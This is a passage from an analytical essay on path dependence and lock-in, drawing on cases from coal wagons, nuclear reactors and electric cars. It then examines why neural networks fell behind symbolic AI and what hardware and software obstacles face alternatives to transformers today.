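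David replied in 1997 and 2000 that the idea of third-degree path dependence was incoherent and that his critics had misunderstood what was at issue. Puffert objects more narrowly that the cases David and Arthur cite typically involve people who could not foresee how the technologies would develop, so showing that nobody could have corrected the mistake does not refute David and Arthur. They used "lock-in" to mean a stable outcome that lasts because no one can profitably change it. The three degrees also leave out who gains. A firm that loses a standards war may be ruined even if its customers are no worse off.

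Both sides can therefore agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether it is lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis's test is useful to a government deciding whether to intervene now, but it is harder to apply when more testing could have supplied the missing knowledge. They classify Cowan's model of untested technologies as third-degree path dependence, because his planner counts the benefits of experimentation that private adopters ignore. On that reasoning, a mistake nobody foresaw may still have been avoidable if a few more trials would have revealed it at a reasonable cost.

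### Britain's coal wagons

The clearest candidate for a large, avoidable loss is the small coal wagon, which British railways kept using until the mid-twentieth century. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking these wagons in 1915. According to Puffert, the historian Peter Scott calculated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%, and that the investment would have returned about 24% a year to society.

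The railways could not earn that return. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to compensate the owners heavily. A railway would also have saved little until it had replaced a large share of the old wagons. Britain nationalised both the railways and the collieries after the Second World War, and replacement soon followed.

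Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons on the grounds that they let coal users take small deliveries and avoid the cost of road haulage, but Scott found that few users benefited in this way. Scott makes a good case that the wagons were inefficient, and in this case the alternative was known. It is less certain that the wagons meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, since Scott did not work out whether the savings would have covered the cost of changing the ownership rules. The case shows that the barrier to a better technology can be legal, and extra spending on the technology will not remove a legal barrier.

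### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to the race between routes to advanced intelligence, because a few governments and large firms made the choices and nobody knew how good the options were. Most reactors need a coolant to carry heat away and a moderator to slow the neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Early British and French power stations used carbon dioxide gas and graphite instead, while Canada developed a design based on heavy water. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, but light-water reactors dominate today.

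Robin Cowan traced this reversal in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). The US Navy needed a compact reactor for submarines and chose one cooled by pressurised water. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, its engineers knew that design best. The plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957, used a reactor developed from the naval programme. Puffert's summary of Cowan stresses that, because of Cold War politics, the government cared more about demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology than about finding the most efficient design.

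Subsidies then widened the lead. The American government paid for much of the early development and supplied enriched uranium, which light-water reactors need, to European buyers on favourable terms. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices, losing money to win orders. Each plant gave engineers more experience with light-water reactors, which made them the sensible choice for the next customer even if another design had more potential.

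This is strong evidence that the order of events affected the outcome, but the evidence that light water was the worse choice is much weaker. Cowan argued from physics and engineering that other designs might have been superior after the same amount of development. Gas-cooled reactors, for example, can run at higher temperatures and so turn more of their heat into electricity. But fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power, so a more efficient reactor may still produce more expensive electricity if it is harder to build.

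In the 1960s the British government chose a domestic design, the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor, over an American light-water one for its second generation of nuclear power stations. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme* notes that critics have called this one of the worst decisions a British government has made. Construction of the first station, Dungeness B, started in 1965, but it did not supply electricity until 1983.

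A critic of Cowan could cite Dungeness as proof that gas cooling was no better. Cowan could answer that Britain built only seven such stations, to several different designs, and so gained little of the experience that had made light water cheaper. Both readings fit the facts, and choosing between them would require comparing gas-cooled and light-water reactors with similar amounts of construction behind them. No country has built enough gas-cooled reactors to make that comparison. Britain's experience does at least suggest that turning away from the leading technology can be very expensive for a government, particularly if it does so alone.

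### Car makers' patents

The keyboard, wagon and reactor examples each cover a single contest between technologies, but Aghion, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, looked for path dependence across a whole industry. They collected car-industry patents from 80 countries over several decades and sorted them into "dirty" ones, for internal combustion engines, and "clean" ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles. They asked what led a firm to patent more of one kind than the other.

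The economists used fuel prices to measure the effect of incentives. A firm whose main markets tax petrol heavily has more reason to work on clean cars than a firm whose customers buy cheap fuel. The economists calculated the fuel price each firm faced, based on its mix of markets. They also counted the firm's earlier patents of each kind, and those of other inventors in the places where its researchers worked.

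When fuel prices were 10% higher, firms produced about 10% more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Firms with many combustion-engine patents tended to keep producing them, and past work by nearby inventors also pulled firms toward combustion engines. Carbon taxes would therefore have to overcome the industry's accumulated knowledge of combustion engines as well as the current difference in cost.

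Some of this persistence may reflect lasting differences between firms, such as one company always having been good at engines, and statistical controls can remove only part of that. Patent counts also don't show that the neglected technology was better. But the study does show persistence in research itself, whereas the earlier cases concern what people bought or built. Firms also shifted their research when prices changed, which suggests that their past research had only a limited influence on what they did next. In Arthur's model, by contrast, a small subsidy has no effect once one technology is far enough ahead.

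### How common is lock-in?

David warned in 1985 that his account of the QWERTY keyboard could not establish how common such lock-in is, and later research has not produced a figure either. Economists pick cases because they are famous or look strange, so counting those cases cannot show how often the better technology won.

Liebowitz and Margolis pointed to many leading technologies that were later displaced, such as mainframes by personal computers and DOS by Windows. Closer study has also weakened some of the best-known examples of lock-in, including VHS's victory over Betamax. VHS could record for longer, and early Betamax cassettes could not hold a full game of American football. Puffert accepts that Liebowitz and Margolis refuted the claim that the worse format won. He also cites research by Cusumano and colleagues which found that suppliers increasingly backed VHS because they saw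 others doing so. A market with strong increasing returns can evidently still settle on a good product.

In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether people in a laboratory market would stay with an inferior product, and found no case where they did. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they concluded that examples were so scarce, in real markets and in the laboratory, that lock-in to a worse product was mainly a theorists' worry. Their result supports Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about known and avoidable mistakes, because it suggests that people can move together to a better product when they can tell which one it is. The result is less relevant to reactors or research programmes, where finding out which option is better may take decades and billions of dollars.

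It is hard to prove that a losing technology was better, because a technology usually stops improving when people stop using it. Comparing the two technologies as they are today favors the winner, which was developed further because it won. Comparing the winner with an imagined, equally developed version of the loser favors the loser, because the faults that development would have revealed are still unknown. Cowan's case for other reactors has this second weakness, and so would a similar case for an untried AI design.

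It is easier to judge whether the worse technology won when the losing one is still in use at full scale, as it is with railway gauges. The most common gauge, the distance between the rails, is 4 feet 8½ inches. George Stephenson took it from the mining tramway where he gained his early experience and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Other countries did build broad-gauge lines, so engineers have long experience of both. According to Puffert, many now think Stephenson's gauge is narrower than ideal and would choose a broader one if starting afresh, but don't think the gain would justify the cost of conversion. Having a mixture of gauges has cost railways much more than choosing a slightly narrow one. Spain, whose track is broader than that of neighbouring France, has put off converting it because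 of the estimated $5 billion cost.

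## What lets a technology that fell behind catch up?

Most technologies that fall behind do not yet work well enough in some respect, and money alone may not fix the problem. Whether they catch up depends mainly on what the problem is and who has a reason to solve it. Spain's railways were an easier case, because engineers know how to build track of either gauge and Spain could convert whenever it chose to pay.

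A technology may have several bottlenecks at once. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker applies to computing the "Anna Karenina principle", under which a project fails if any one of several conditions is missing. Removing one obstacle may therefore bring no visible improvement while another remains. Cowan's planner, who gives up on a new technology after a few early failures, would be especially likely to abandon such a technology.

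### Four kinds of bottleneck

Progress in the leading technology sometimes removes a rival's bottleneck. For example, AI research can supply the image recognition that brain emulation needs. This help grows as the leading technology pulls ahead, so it tends to come late. The rival may therefore be advancing fastest just before the leading technology reaches advanced intelligence first.

A technology that fell behind can also catch up by using a component developed for an unrelated industry. Camcorder buyers funded batteries that later went into cars, and video game players funded chips that later trained neural networks. The technology's developers get the component cheaply, but they don't control the timetable and may have to adapt the component a lot. Existing infrastructure can help in the same way. Kirsi Kotilainen and colleagues (2019) point out that electric cars benefit from the wiring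 already in buildings and from lessons learned in wind-power projects.

Other bottlenecks can be removed only by direct spending, because nobody outside the route needs the missing part. Hooker estimated that developing a next-generation chip would cost $30 million to $80 million and take two to three years. Companies will pay that for a chip with a proven market, but she expected funding to remain the bottleneck for hardware with no immediate commercial use, such as chips modelled on neurons. Crowding out does the most damage to a route with this kind of bottleneck, because nobody else will develop the missing part if the route's backers leave.

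Physics, biology and law set the remaining limits. More money can't make a child grow up in five years, and Hooker cites lead times of 10 to 20 years for hardware based on new materials. A government can lift a legal limit quickly, however. Physical limits often apply to one design and not to the whole technology. A lead-acid battery stores around 35 watt-hours per kilogram, and better factories could never have made it store five times as much, but lithium-ion cells, which use different chemistry, can store that much.

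### The arithmetic of catching up

A speed-up rarely covers all the work that remains. Let T be the number of years a route still needs at its present pace, p the share of that time which the speed-up affects, and k the number of times faster the affected part becomes. The time left is then:

T × ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component can improve a whole machine.

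If a route needs 30 more years and better AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, that 80% takes 2.4 years instead of 24. The other 20% still takes 6 years, so the route needs 8.4 years in total. It can never take less than 6 years, however fast the affected part becomes. The table gives the years left for a 30-year route under other assumptions.

| Share of the work affected | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | A hundred times as fast | Instantaneous |
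|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 15 |
| 80% | 18 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 95% | 15.8 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Once a speed-up is large, spreading it to more of the work helps more than increasing it further. If 80% of the work is already ten times faster, making that share a hundred times faster saves about two years, while extending the tenfold speed-up to 95% of the work saves four.

The rival catches up only if it can finish before the leader settles the race, either by reaching the goal or by getting too far ahead for anyone to switch. If the leader needs ten years, a rival on a 30-year route must do at least 74% of the work ten times faster. If the leader needs five years, that share rises to 93%. Nobody knows these shares precisely for a real route, and a small error can change the outcome. With a tenfold speed-up on 80% of the work, the rival finishes in 8.4 years and beats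 a ten-year deadline, but with 70% it takes 11.1 years and misses it.

The formula assumes that the speed-up begins at once. Suppose instead that it begins in five years and the route continues at its old pace until then. If the mix of work stays the same, the remaining 25 years' worth takes another 7 years, for a total of 12. An AI tool that researchers can use today therefore helps a rival route much more than a better one that appears just before the deadline.

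The formula also assumes that the steps happen in sequence. If two teams could do the 24 years of work and the 6 years of work in parallel, the route would take 24 years without any help. Speeding up the longer part fourfold would cut this to 6 years, and speeding it up further would make no difference because the shorter part would still take 6 years.

### How electric cars came back

American manufacturers built about 4,200 cars in 1900, and more than a third of them were electric. Petrol cars soon took over. In *Prospects for Electric Vehicles*, Sperling (1996) blames the electric car's defeat on sparse charging facilities, poor batteries and a poor fit with the market of the time. More reliable batteries, including Thomas Edison's nickel-iron design, brought a brief revival after about 1907, but many households still had little use for a car with a short range. Progress in electrical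 engineering also helped the petrol car. In 1912 Cadillac introduced an electric starter motor, which spared drivers the heavy and sometimes dangerous hand crank and so removed one of the main reasons to choose an electric car.

Economists have argued about this defeat in much the same terms as QWERTY. In the collection *Electric Vehicles*, Robin Cowan and Staffan Hultén ask whether the problem was "entrenchment" or "technical impossibility", and James Foreman-Peck asks whether the electric car was "locked out". Filling stations, mechanics' skills and drivers' habits all favoured petrol. But navies and telephone companies also had reason to want better batteries, since they used them in submarines and exchanges throughout the twentieth century, and for most of that time they could not buy one light and cheap enough for a good electric car. Battery chemistry therefore probably explains more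 of the delay than petrol's lead does, although a large electric-car industry would have given chemists a stronger reason to look for something better.

*Escaping lock-in* (Cowan and Hultén, 1996) lists six things that might bring back a technology that fell behind: a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, a technological breakthrough, a change in taste, a niche market and new scientific results. Electric cars benefited from several of these, starting with regulation in the 1990s, when California's Zero Emission Vehicle programme began pressing carmakers to sell them. General Motors and Toyota both wanted an advanced rechargeable battery from the company Ovonic. *Public policy industrial innovation and the zero emission vehicle* (Eisler, 2021) reports that Ovonic had developed the technology for consumer electronics and that adapting it to drive a car was difficult.

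The battery that eventually succeeded in electric cars came from consumer electronics. Sony began selling lithium-ion cells in 1991 and used them in its camcorders. Over the next two decades, buyers of phones and laptops paid for bigger factories and better cells. Tesla's first car, the Roadster, launched in 2008 with a battery pack of about 6,800 cells of a size common in laptops.

Even then, batteries were far too expensive for most drivers. McKerracher, of the research firm BloombergNEF, puts the average price of a lithium-ion pack at $1,474 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and $108 in 2025, a fall of 93%. At the 2010 price, a 60-kilowatt-hour pack for a family car would have cost about $88,000. Kothari (2026), in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, reports that packs for electric cars averaged $104 per kilowatt-hour in 2026. At that price, the same pack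 would cost about $6,200.

Consumer electronics accounted for only part of the progress. Governments and carmakers helped pay for the rest by creating a market for electric cars while they were still expensive. Issues in Science and Technology's *No Time for Pessimism about Electric Cars* describes a $7,500 American tax credit, created by Congress in 2008, and a national goal, set in 2009, of a million plug-in cars by 2015. The credit would buy about 5 kilowatt-hours of battery at the 2010 price and 72 at the 2026 price, enough for the whole pack in many cars. Arthur found that small subsidies cannot undo lock-in, but the electric car's history suggests that a subsidy too small to work at first can become effective once progress elsewhere has narrowed the gap.

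Electric cars took more than a century to match petrol cars on price in some countries. Carmakers long regarded $100 per kilowatt-hour as the battery price at which electric cars would become cheaper to buy. A 2026 opinion article in The Straits Times, *Batteries come into focus in this electricity and energy roller-coaster*, reports that electric cars are already far cheaper than petrol cars in China and cost roughly the same in Thailand and Australia.

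Even specialists with good data found the last few years of the fall hard to predict. In 2022 BloombergNEF expected the average pack to cost less than $100 by 2026, according to Energy Monitor's *Lithium-ion battery pack prices rise for first time since 2010* (2022). The average across all uses in 2026 was $117, up 5% that year. Inflation explains part of the miss, but new tariffs and demand for grid storage also pushed prices up. A route that needs another industry's component to get cheaper can be held back by demand from that industry's other customers.

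### Why neural networks fell behind

Neural networks spent several decades behind symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a computer to apply. A neural network instead learns from examples by adjusting the strength, or weight, of the connections between simple units. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, made the idea famous in 1958 with a machine called the perceptron. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold.

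This design cannot solve some easy problems. Suppose the perceptron has two inputs and should answer yes only when exactly one is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. Each input must be enough by itself, so a and b must be greater than t. When both inputs are off, the total is zero and the answer must be no, so t cannot be negative. But then a + b is also greater than t, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on.

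In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved limits of this kind for much larger problems, such as telling whether the number of active inputs is odd or whether a shape is in one piece. Their results applied to perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights. Adding a second layer solves the two-input problem. One unit turns on when at least one input is on, another turns on when both are, and the output unit turns on when the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert had an intuition that machines with more layers were not worth pursuing, but no proof that they would fail.

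Their critics objected that they had criticized the wrong machine. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block wrote in 1970 that they had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. But nobody then had a good way to train the middle layers. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) calls this problem a "reverse salient", a historian's term for the part of a system that lags behind and holds up the rest.

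The interviews in Olazaran (1991), *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, show that the field was in trouble well before 1969, although Minsky later said that the book published that year had put a stop to papers on perceptrons. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ended in 1966. Bernard Widrow, who led another of the main projects, had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. Only Rosenblatt was still working on large perceptrons, and he was planning one called Tobermory that would see, hear and speak.

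Rosenblatt depended on the US Office of Naval Research for funding. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, told Olazaran that the office had $40,000 or $50,000 at the time, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. A Cornell administrator remembered Rosenblatt receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars a year before his funding stopped, so the amounts are uncertain. ARPA chose to fund symbolic AI. Most federal support for AI research came from ARPA and other units of the Defense Department, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The centres that ARPA funded at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford also controlled much of the access to computers.

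Olazaran concludes that researchers rejected neural networks for social rather than logical reasons. They treated proofs about one type of perceptron as a reason to reject the whole approach, and supporters of symbolic AI had the institutions and money to make that interpretation prevail. He shows convincingly that the proofs did not justify the rejection. But he starts from the principle that technical superiority never explains who wins a scientific dispute, so his method ruled out the simpler explanation that neural networks did not yet work very well.

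### Graphics chips and labelled photographs

By the late 1980s researchers could train neural networks with several layers using backpropagation. This method works backwards from an error in the network's output to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts each one slightly. Hooker dates the first version to 1963. Convolutional networks, which are well suited to images, date from 1982, and researchers trained them with backpropagation in 1989. Most of the necessary ideas therefore existed more than twenty years before the field accepted that deep networks, which have many layers, were promising.

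Hooker attributes much of this gap to hardware. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Most of these multiplications are independent, so a machine could do thousands at once. An ordinary processor carries out instructions in sequence and has to fetch data from memory through a narrow channel, which made it too slow to train a network with many layers. Graphics chips, sold for video games, do many simple calculations in parallel, and in the 2000s researchers began to use them for neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips.

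Networks also needed examples to learn from. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs from the web, and paid online workers to label them. In an annual contest, programs trained on 1.2 million of these photographs and then had five guesses, from 1,000 categories, at the main object in each new photograph. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep convolutional network trained on two graphics chips in less than a week. All five of the network's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the new photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

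Entries to such contests usually improve in much smaller steps, and within a few years nearly all the leading entrants had switched to deep networks. Researchers who had spent years on other methods could try a network at little cost because the chips were already on sale. *Neurons spike back*, by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, also credits the revival to massive data and more computing power. Gamers had paid for the chips and the public had uploaded the photographs, so research budgets had to cover only the labelling.

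### Hooker's hardware lottery

Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. In her main example, neural networks lost to symbolic AI because symbolic AI's rules ran well on ordinary processors and were easy to write in LISP and Prolog, the languages AI students had to learn. Anyone building a neural network in the 1980s had to write much of the software from scratch, and suitable tools became common only in the 2000s.

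Engineers tried to build special machines for AI in the 1980s and 1990s. Hooker notes that most of those that went into operation favoured logic programming. Some promising neural-network chips followed, but each new version required expensive custom silicon, and without a consumer market there were too few buyers to cover the cost. Graphics chips avoided this problem because millions of people wanted them for other purposes.

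Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" argues that an idea's success still depends partly on whether it suits the available hardware, and that a poor fit is becoming a bigger disadvantage. When all chips were general-purpose, an unusual idea ran slowly, but so did everyone else's. As manufacturers design chips around today's networks (the transformer fits graphics chips especially well), an idea that needs different operations falls further behind. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips optimised for neural networks.

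The thesis explains how a good idea can look bad for decades, but not how often this happens. Historians know that hardware held neural networks back only because neural networks succeeded once suitable hardware arrived. An idea that failed without getting suitable hardware might be as good as neural networks or might be worthless. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and capsule networks may simply have been a poor design.

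Poor fit with existing hardware can also be a sensible reason to wait. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes the hardware lottery as having benefits as well as harms, because concentrating on ideas that today's machines can run speeds up progress on those ideas. Researchers can also influence which hardware gets made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to produce it. That option is realistic for a field with money and customers, but neural-network researchers in 1970 had neither.

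### Locked out, or not yet workable?

Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, thought more money would have made little difference. He told Olazaran that there was no way to build what Rosenblatt wanted, and that a large machine would have been pointless. Yovits was defending his own agency's decisions, but the speed of computers at the time supports him. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of 1976, could do at most 160 million calculations a second. The two chips behind the 2012 result could together do about 3 trillion, so on paper the Cray would have needed about 300 years for the same training.

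Special-purpose hardware could have narrowed this gap, but it would have been expensive. A reader commenting on *the perceptron controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that neural networks arriving 20 years earlier would probably have needed unaffordable amounts of silicon. Ordinary computers saved silicon by reusing one small calculating circuit for every step, whereas a parallel network needs many circuits and connections at once.

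In 1997 the American government's ASCI Red supercomputer, which cost around $50 million, could do about a trillion calculations a second. It could in principle have completed the 2012 training in under a month, although nobody had yet collected the photographs it needed. So large networks were unworkable at any realistic price for roughly the first 25 years after 1969, but might have been workable during the next 15 if a backer had been willing to spend tens of millions of dollars on an unpopular idea. The second period looks more like lock-in, or at least neglect. The dates are rough, since a determined programme to build neural-network chips might have succeeded sooner.

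More money for Rosenblatt might have produced a good training method years earlier. But neural networks needed both better training methods and faster chips to catch up, and work on the two went on in parallel, so researchers with backpropagation in 1970 would still have had to wait for the hardware. In the meantime, they would have learned more from small networks, and banks might have had machines to read handwritten cheques before the 1990s.

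Symbolic AI's lead also explains less of the hardware shortage than Olazaran's account might suggest. It helps explain why Rosenblatt could not get grants, but chip makers concentrated on general-purpose processors because their customers wanted to run many different programs and because those processors kept getting faster. Businesses would still have bought the same computers if symbolic AI had failed in 1965.

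A trailing technology also needs people who can use a new component when it arrives. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough. According to Hooker, no continuous path led from Babbage's ideas to modern computing after he died in 1871, and others had to rediscover the main ones about a century later. Neural networks fared better because a few researchers kept working on them through the 1970s, among them Hinton in Britain, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Many of them worked in neuroscience or psychology, where symbolic AI researchers did not control the funding.

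## What makes alternatives to large language models hard to pursue?

Neural networks recovered once researchers could run them on graphics chips. Those chips now suit transformers much better than they suit most rival designs, as Hooker warned. A team trying to build advanced AI another way must also write more of its own software, compete on benchmarks that transformers lead, and bid against AI companies for staff and computers. These obstacles would exist even if the rival design were better, and they hold some designs back much more than others.

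### Why transformers suit graphics chips

A transformer represents a text as a table of numbers, with a row for each token (a word or part of a word). Most of its computation is multiplying this table by other tables that hold the model's weights. During training, a chip can process every token in a passage at once, whereas the recurrent networks that came before transformers had to process them one after another.

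Multiplying large tables is efficient because the chip can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. Two tables of 128 rows and 128 columns together contain 32,768 numbers, and multiplying them takes about 2.1 million multiplications, so each number is used in 128 of them. Fetching is slow, so a calculation that used each number only once would leave most of the chip idle.

Chip makers have added special circuits for multiplying matrices, called matrix units. On NVIDIA's H100, a chip widely used for AI, the matrix units can do about 989 trillion operations a second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). A design that cannot use the matrix units must therefore need only about a sixteenth as many operations to run as fast as one that can.

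The gap between the speed of matrix multiplication and that of other arithmetic is growing. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (Wu, Korhonen and Carabano Bravo, 2026) reports that AMD doubled the matrix speed of each computing unit between its last two generations of data-centre chips but left the speed of most other arithmetic unchanged. It finds a similar imbalance in NVIDIA's chips. More specialised AI chips do not help either, because they also devote much of their area to matrix multiplication, according to *LENS* (2026).

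Even transformers contain a step that suits the hardware poorly. Softmax, which turns comparisons between tokens into weights that add up to one, normally runs outside the matrix units. Wu and colleagues at AMD estimate that when the chip rounds numbers to four or six bits to save time, softmax and related steps take more than twice as long as the multiplications around them. They rewrote softmax so that the matrix units do most of it. Together with the rounding, this made attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens, 2.1 to 3.2 times as fast as the usual 16-bit version. NVIDIA instead doubled the speed of the circuits that softmax relies on in one recent chip, according to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026). No chip company is doing similar work for a rival design with an awkward step of its own.

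### Sparse, spiking and analogue designs

In a sparse network most weights or signals are zero, so in principle a computer could skip most of the arithmetic. To make models that people could understand, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The part of a sparse model that performed a given task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability. But the nonzero weights were scattered across the weight matrices. Matrix units process solid blocks of numbers, and they take as long on a block that is nearly all zeros as on a full one.

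Programmers have partly worked around this. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a method that keeps the weights compressed in memory, then puts the zeros back so that the matrix units can process full blocks, which reduces the data fetched but not the arithmetic. The method in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) still runs slower than NVIDIA's software for ordinary tables when arithmetic limits the speed.

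Gao and colleagues think that scattered weights would be at a disadvantage even on a chip built for them. Such a chip would need wiring to bring any weight to any arithmetic circuit, and the wiring would take up space that a conventional chip can fill with more circuits. They argue from general principles of chip design, which is weaker evidence than a test. If they are right, a physical bottleneck holds back extreme sparsity, rather than the popularity of transformers.

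Spiking networks imitate the brain more closely. Each unit stays silent until its accumulated input crosses a threshold, then sends a pulse. Neuromorphic chips can leave silent units idle, and some have no common clock to synchronize their parts. *SpikingBrain* (2025) points out that graphics chips run on a fixed clock whether or not any unit has fired, so they cannot take full advantage of silent units.

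In *SymbolicLight V1*, Liu (2026) measured the performance of a partly spiking language model on a graphics chip. About 90% of the sampled outputs from the model's spiking encoder were zero. The model generated 22.8 tokens a second, compared with 91.5 for a transformer of similar size, and used roughly three times as much energy per token. Liu's program did not skip the zeros, so the speed and energy figures reflect a poor fit between the model and the way it was run, and are little guide to what spiking could achieve on suitable hardware. The model was also 7.7% worse on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a different chip would not change that. Liu worked alone and with small models, so the exact numbers are tentative.

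Spiking designs look better on hardware built for them. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a language model on Intel's experimental Loihi 2 chip that used up to ten times less energy than small graphics chips for portable devices and ran up to four times as fast. Such savings are easy to overstate because, as *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) points out, many published estimates leave out the energy needed to run each neuron's internal dynamics.

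Neuromorphic chips are also difficult to build. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) notes that the software tools for designing clockless circuits are immature. It proposes a small addition to a conventional processor, which ran a spiking network with up to 4.4 times the energy efficiency of a leading specialised chip. Such an addition would help spiking networks but hurt the companies that make neuromorphic chips.

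Anyone with a learning method that exploits the physical behaviour of analogue chips has to build the hardware before finding out whether the method works at scale, because graphics chips can only simulate that behaviour slowly. Analogue chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a component. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents on a shared wire add up, so the chip multiplies a table of weights by a row of numbers in a single physical step. Transformers need this operation, but the components vary, drift and pick up noise, and converting signals between analogue and digital form uses up part of the energy saved.

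### Software for one maker's chips

Most AI researchers build models in PyTorch, a free library of ready-made parts. PyTorch runs heavy calculations using short, highly tuned programs called kernels. Programmers write kernels for NVIDIA's chips in CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes NVIDIA's dominance mainly to the maturity of CUDA and the tools around it. Leaving CUDA is expensive enough that NVIDIA keeps its lead even when rival chips have equal or better specifications.

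Moving a kernel to another maker's chip can require redesigning the kernel. One fast NVIDIA kernel for attention divides its workers into groups that fetch data and groups that calculate. AMD's chips assign storage to every group in advance, so the groups that only fetched data would have held storage they did not need, and Wu and colleagues could not copy the design.

A company can stop depending on NVIDIA and still depend on transformers. Google is large enough to afford the switch from CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and trains its models on chips it designed itself. But those chips, like NVIDIA's, specialise in matrix multiplication, and Google still builds transformers.

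A researcher can run almost any new design in PyTorch on an NVIDIA chip, but it will often run slowly until somebody writes good kernels for it. Early comparisons with transformers therefore test a first implementation against one that engineers have tuned for years. AI agents that write kernels may reduce this disadvantage.

In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) at Sakana AI and NVIDIA trained transformers in which more than 99% of the signals inside certain blocks were zero, with almost no loss of ability. Those blocks do most of a large model's arithmetic, so skipping the zeros should have made a large model run about twice as fast. Standard sparse kernels can run slower than ordinary ones. The researchers' new kernels made the models up to 20.5% faster to run and up to 21.9% faster to train, but even with this expert programming,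 most of the theoretical saving was not achieved.

### Benchmarks, peer review and careers

In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) describe how benchmarks can reinforce an approach's lead. Transformers and other neural networks score best on the popular tests, so they attract researchers, computing power and better software, which raise their scores further. Nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty explicitly as probabilities, would do after the same investment. Adjusting scores for the computing and tuning behind each entry would help, but Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept that it would not make up for the extra hours researchers have spent improving neural networks.

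Showing that benchmarks can be poor measures of merit is easier than measuring this feedback. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) cites research on metric learning, in which a model learns to measure how similar two items are. That research found very little progress over a decade after accounting for greater computing power, although newer methods had seemed to beat older ones. In image recognition, older convolutional networks became competitive with transformers after engineers gave them some of the transformers' design improvements, which showed that part of the transformers' apparent advantage had come from better engineering around the core idea.

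Reviewers at AI conferences usually want a new method to beat strong existing ones. This is reasonable, but young designs will often fall short. In early 2024 a leading conference, ICLR, rejected Mamba, a design by Albert Gu and Tri Dao that does not use attention, partly because reviewers wanted more benchmark results. Gu and Dao had already published the paper and code online, other groups were building on them, and another conference gave Mamba an award later that year. The case shows that rejection matters less when researchers can try an idea immediately on chips they already have. It does not prove a bias against unfamiliar designs, since ICLR rejects most submissions.

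Careers probably matter more. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that researchers have spent years refining their intuitions about what makes neural networks work, and anyone who moves to a very different approach loses much of the benefit. How much expertise carries over depends on how different the new approach is. An engineer who has trained large transformers already knows most of what it takes to train a large Mamba model, but not how to design a clockless chip. High pay also makes the move more costly. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few researchers get offers like that, but a university group or a small company with an unproven idea must recruit from the same pool of people.

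### Competition for chips, memory and power

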